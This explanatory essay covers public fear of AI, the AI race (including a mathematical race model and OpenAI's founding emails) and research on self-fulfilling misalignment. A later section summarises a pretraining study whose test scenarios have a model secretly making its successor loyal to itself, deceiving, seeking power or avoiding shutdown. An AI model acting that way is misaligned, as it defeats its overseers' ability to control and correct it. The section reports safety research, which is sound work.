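Sceptics suspect that AI companies encourage fear because it helps them. A warning that a product could change the world is also good advertising, and Anthropic was preparing to go public the same autumn its chief executive called for restraint. Safety rules can cost a small company far more, relative to its income, than a large one. Competitors who agree to release new products more slowly may be acting as a cartel, so companies would want protection from antitrust law first. Townhall calls their request for an exemption "dubious".

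A warning can be both self-serving and correct. DuPont expected to profit from replacing CFCs, which made the ozone treaty easier to achieve, but the ozone hole was still real. Executives' motives are therefore weak evidence about the size of the danger, though they are a good reason to examine the remedies executives propose. Outside evaluators who can publish bad findings are a burden to the company that admits them. An antitrust exemption could let the leading companies divide up a market, so a regulator would need to ensure that they coordinate only on safety. California's law applies its strictest duties only to the largest developers, which makes it hard to describe as a way to crush start-ups.

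AI companies' self-interest also doesn't explain most of the fear. The residents who voted against data centres didn't benefit OpenAI or Anthropic, and the industry lobbied against many of the politicians those residents elected.

### When fear does harm

*Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that fear is leading to harmful policies. The institute accepts that communities should decide about data centres on their own land, but it opposes the national ban that Senator Bernie Sanders wants, arguing that a ban would hold back innovation and override local decisions. It adds that companies can build elsewhere, citing Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. A data-centre industry representative told the Associated Press that communities which refuse projects may lose tax revenue and payments from technology companies.

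Fear could also delay things people want. A data centre may run both a hospital's diagnostic software and an office-automation system, and a moratorium stops both. The American nuclear slowdown shows that refusing one technology can leave people with a dirtier one.

The usual reply is that a pause is reversible, while a permanent loss of human control is not. This is a good reason to accept some delay that may prove unnecessary, but only if the delay reduces the risk. If a Texas moratorium just sends a data centre to Oklahoma, Texans lose the tax revenue and nobody is better protected from obsolescence. Outside evaluators and incident reports may reduce some risks at a much lower cost, though they do little about jobs.

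Measures against one feared outcome can make another more likely. Townhall proposes that AI companies devote at least 75% of their computing power to serving businesses, researchers and the public, instead of using most of it to build better AI. This could reduce the danger of AI systems improving themselves beyond human control. But it would also give businesses far more AI labour, which could displace workers sooner.

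The Cato Institute's example of an exaggerated fear is election disinformation, which many people expected AI to spread in 2024 and again in 2026. The institute argues that neither election suffered the predicted disruption and that voters are better at judging what they read than the alarmists assumed. It also mentions that AI companies set up "war rooms" to watch for interference, so the alarm may have been false or may have prompted precautions that worked. A researcher could test this by comparing elections with similar AI tools but different precautions.

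### Fast responses to visible harm

Some responses in 2026 were quick. The White House accord came about two months after the employees' letter, whereas the treaty on CFCs came 13 years after the first warning about them. The accord was faster partly because it is voluntary and its signatories commit to much less. Binding rules take longer, and many of the newly elected politicians don't take office until January 2027. Meanwhile, Anthropic has been delegating more of its research to Claude.

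Nearly all these responses followed something people could see or measure, such as a break-in, a building site or an electricity bill. Gradual disempowerment may not produce anything similar, since no regulator receives an incident report when an employer hires fewer graduates. Better statistics could make such losses visible, but someone would still have to act on them.

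## Can fear of AI make AI more dangerous?

A warning can also help cause what it predicts, as the rumour does in Merton's example of a bank run. Fear of AI could do this in two ways. People who fear what a rival will do with AI may hurry to build it first. And chatbots may pick up the feared behaviour from the human writing they learn from, which includes many stories and essays about AI turning on its makers.

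### A laboratory to rival Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to ask whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so he suggested it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email is in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, a collection of messages released through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. By December the two men and a group of researchers had founded OpenAI as a non-profit.

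The competitor they had in mind was DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* describes DeepMind's success as probably one of the main reasons for founding OpenAI. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won. He told his colleagues to pay whatever it took to get the best researchers. A few days earlier he had written that it is far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them.

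Musk repeated the story under oath in April 2026, testifying that OpenAI exists because Larry Page of Google called him a "specieist", someone who favours people over future digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk was then seeking more than $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, claiming they had betrayed OpenAI's mission, so he had a reason to make that mission sound noble. The emails are better evidence because he wrote them before the dispute.

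The founders soon feared one another as well. In 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever reminded Musk that they all worried about DeepMind's Demis Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", and said it would therefore be a bad idea to give Musk the power to create one. Musk left in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023, according to OpenAI's timeline (2024). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that other researchers, alarmed by how fast OpenAI was moving, had already left to found Anthropic, which added another competitor. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models gives much the same reason as Altman's email: if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have careful developers at the frontier.

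### How a race can erode precautions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this problem in which $n$ teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of precautions $s$ between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). A team's score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's precautions are 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

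Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ measures enmity. If $e$ is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If $e$ is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its precautions slightly raises its chance of winning by $1/\mu$ for each unit of the cut, and taking the win from a rival is worth $s \times e$. But the team would have won anyway $1/n$ of the time, and in those cases it has added risk for nothing. Precautions settle where the gain equals the loss:

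$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at 1, if the formula gives more than 1. More teams or more enmity mean fewer precautions. A larger $\mu$ means more, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

Armstrong and his co-authors also work out what happens when teams know their own skill, or everyone's. With $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

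| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's skill | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of the teams' skill raises the danger because teams can then tell when skipping precautions would help them win. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. Less enmity reduces the danger considerably. If enmity ($e$) falls to 0.5, two teams that know each other's skill have a 23% chance of disaster instead of 42%.

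Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. When teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With $\mu = 5$ and $e = 0.5$, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

This model implies that Altman and Musk probably made an accident more likely by giving DeepMind a serious competitor. But it covers only accidents, and Altman and Musk also feared what Google might do with an AI that worked perfectly. A second laboratory could make a rushed mistake more likely and still reduce the danger of one company controlling everything. The model also assumes that all safety work puts a team at a disadvantage, although customers prefer a system that follows instructions and doesn't leak their data. It has no regulator, so it can't show how outsiders might use information about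 the teams to make them safer.

The $s \times e$ term may be the most useful part of the model. Beating a hated rival is worth a lot to a team that expects the AI to work, but little to one that expects a disaster whoever builds it. Fear of rivals therefore speeds up the race, while fear of the technology itself slows it down. Altman's email expresses both fears, but the belief that nobody could stop AI left only the fear of rivals to act on.

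### Talking about a race

Wrongly believing that a rival is close can be as dangerous as having a close rival. When everyone's skill is known, the leader in the model sets its precautions equal to its lead divided by $e$. With $e = 1$ and a lead of 0.8, the chance of disaster is 20%. If exaggerated reports convince the leader that its lead is only 0.3, it cuts its precautions to 0.3 and the chance rises to 70%. Musk's rule about overestimating competitors is sensible for winning a race, but it can make disaster more likely.

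In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh treat talk of an AI race as a separate risk from the race. They warn that a race may encourage developers to neglect safety and may make conflict between countries more likely. They also look for ways of describing AI that would encourage cooperation instead. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) likewise argued that describing AI development as an arms race creates new dangers.

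Transformer's article, based on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, describes how this talk developed in the United States. In 2017 China announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California safety bill warned that it would let China take the lead, and OpenAI's later advice to the Trump administration mentioned China more than 30 times.

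China's main plan for AI doesn't mention AGI, according to Transformer. It is mostly about using AI throughout the economy, and the government hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require. This makes a secret Chinese sprint to AGI less likely, but the competition is still real. Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, and a company can cut corners to sell a better chatbot even if it isn't trying to build AGI.

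Talk of an AI race can also weaken people in the rival country who want restraint. In 2025 the American government opened its AI plan by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that the story of a race will become a self-fulfilling prophecy, as the expectation of war between two nations does in Merton's example. The story hasn't ruled out cooperation so far, since the American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI.

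### Would the race have happened anyway?

The obvious reply is that companies would have raced to build AI even if nobody had feared it, because it promised enormous profits. DeepMind was already five years old when Altman wrote to Musk. Facebook is an even better example, because it was investing in AI while its chief executive dismissed the danger. Mark Zuckerberg called Musk's fears "hysterical" in 2016. In 2015, Musk had insisted on announcing $1 billion for OpenAI because a smaller sum would look hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending.

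Sutskever gave a technical reason in a July 2017 email that OpenAI later released. He argued that the oldest and simplest ideas about neural networks were right and had only needed faster computers. He expected researchers to find the right methods once they had enough hardware. If so, the timing of advanced AI depended mainly on chips, which were improving for other reasons.

OpenAI also had more than one reason to become a profit-seeking company. When Musk read about China's plan that July, he called it "maybe another reason to change course". But he said the trigger for the next step should be the August win by OpenAI's software over top players of the video game Dota 2. By then the founders knew they needed far more computing power than donations were likely to buy.

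Still, one competitor can bring a technology forward by years. Google had a chatbot called LaMDA by 2021 but kept it from the general public. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red". Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to users in March 2023. Google would probably have released one eventually, but the timing suggests that OpenAI made it do so sooner, leaving people less time to prepare.

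Fear may have helped DeepMind too. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, a LessWrong discussion, links to a February 2023 post by Altman about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. Altman wrote that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind raise money and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but DeepMind's founders did move in the same circles as Yudkowsky.

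One could measure the effect of fear by checking whether laboratories raised their spending after a warning or after a technical success, and whether companies whose leaders dismissed the danger moved more slowly. Internal records showing that managers shortened a safety test because of a rival's release date would be even better evidence. A commenter on the email archive suspects that people like Musk would have found some reason to build AGI themselves, whatever Page had said. That is plausible for Musk but less so for the researchers he recruited, some of whom turned down higher pay elsewhere. The evidence so far suggests that fear influenced who built AI, and how early, more than whether anyone built it.

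### Learning from stories about bad machines

A warning might also affect an AI system directly. In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. Later they train it to behave as a helpful assistant. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of treacherous AI may predict that an AI assistant would be treacherous, and then act that way itself.

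Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out this hypothesis in 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. He wanted laboratories to test it and, if it proved right, change how they train their models. A later model picked up the Sydney persona from text, which is a natural example of something similar. But that text included Sydney's own conversations, so the example doesn't show that warnings alone would have the same effect.

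Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran what they describe as the first controlled test. They trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. This is tiny by the standards of 2026. Each version read about 550 billion tokens, and the main versions differed only in what they read about AI:

- The ordinary version read normal web text.
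- The filtered version read text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, along with fictional villains such as HAL 9000. The blocklist caught about 9% of the documents.
- Another version read normal text plus about 1% of invented articles, stories and lectures in which AI systems behaved badly.
- The last version read normal text plus about 1% of similar documents in which AI systems faced the same temptations and behaved well.

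The researchers then asked each version to choose between two actions in thousands of invented situations. In one, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources. Another 1,503 questions, based on textbooks, had no matching documents, so the researchers could use them to test whether the lesson carried over to new situations.

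| Version | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Extra stories of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of good AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra stories of bad AI had a surprisingly small effect. They added six points on the questions they covered and nothing on the others (a model choosing at random would score 50%). The filtered version gives stronger support to Turner's hypothesis. But the blocklist removed news, science fiction and ordinary technical writing as well as warnings, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from removing the warnings.

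The good stories kept much of their effect after the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on them made bad choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary version. The version trained on extra stories of bad AI also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a lot of text about bad behaviour may recognise it more clearly, which makes it easier to train away. But other versions, given the bad stories only near the end of pretraining, stayed worse.

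These results come from multiple-choice questions, and a small model that picks the honest answer might still act differently when it has tools and a long task. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once because of the cost, and their later training was simpler than what leading companies use. Good stories also didn't protect the model from another known problem, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner himself calls self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical".

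The questions are about deception, seeking power and avoiding shutdown, which are ways an AI might rebel. But a perfectly obedient model can still take a clerk's job. If Turner is right, frightening text reduces the chance of the obedience that Fabien Roger counts on, but it has little to do with the economic pressures that Kulveit and his co-authors describe.

### Should people stop writing warnings?

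Even if frightening text makes models worse, one writer who stopped publishing it would change almost nothing. The invented documents in the experiment came to about 5.5 billion tokens. A 10,000-word essay is roughly 13,000 tokens, so it would take more than 400,000 such essays to match them, and the largest models are trained on many times more text than the model in the experiment. A commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* makes the same point about self-censorship. Smaller amounts might matter if they were used late in training, but developers choose the text for that stage.

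Silence would also do harm. Governments limited CFCs because chemists had published their fears, and the employees who asked AI companies to slow down in 2026 had to describe the danger to make their case. If researchers kept quiet to protect the models, the public would hear about AI mainly from the companies selling it.

Developers can remove documents from a training set without removing them from the internet, so filtering does not restrict public debate. Website owners can also ask companies not to collect particular pages, though companies may ignore the request. However, filtering out everything about AI's dangers makes a model less useful to people who want to study those dangers. Tice and colleagues suggest a narrower filter, which would remove details that could help a model misbehave, such as how developers monitor its reasoning.

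Adding good examples worked much better than filtering in the experiment, and doing both worked no better than adding good examples alone. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action, explains what is wrong with it and decides against it, so the model still learns what people are afraid of. Developers can add such documents in the last 1% of pretraining and keep most of the benefit. Adding them lowered the average score on seven tests of ability by two to four points, from 49% for the ordinary version.

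This remedy also needs oversight, because a company could use the same method to teach its model that AI is safe in general or that the company is trustworthy. People increasingly ask chatbots about these subjects. Outside researchers could check for this if companies disclosed what they had added. They could also compare the model's answers about AI risk before and after the additions.

No filter will help with the race between companies and countries, because people read the warnings themselves. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that talk of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to control it, which suits technology companies. This is a fair objection to warnings that whoever builds AI first will rule the world, since every government that believes them has a reason to hurry. It applies much less to a warning that nobody yet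 knows how to control such a machine. A government that believes this would expect to gain little by winning, and has a reason to seek an agreement with its rivals that both sides can check.
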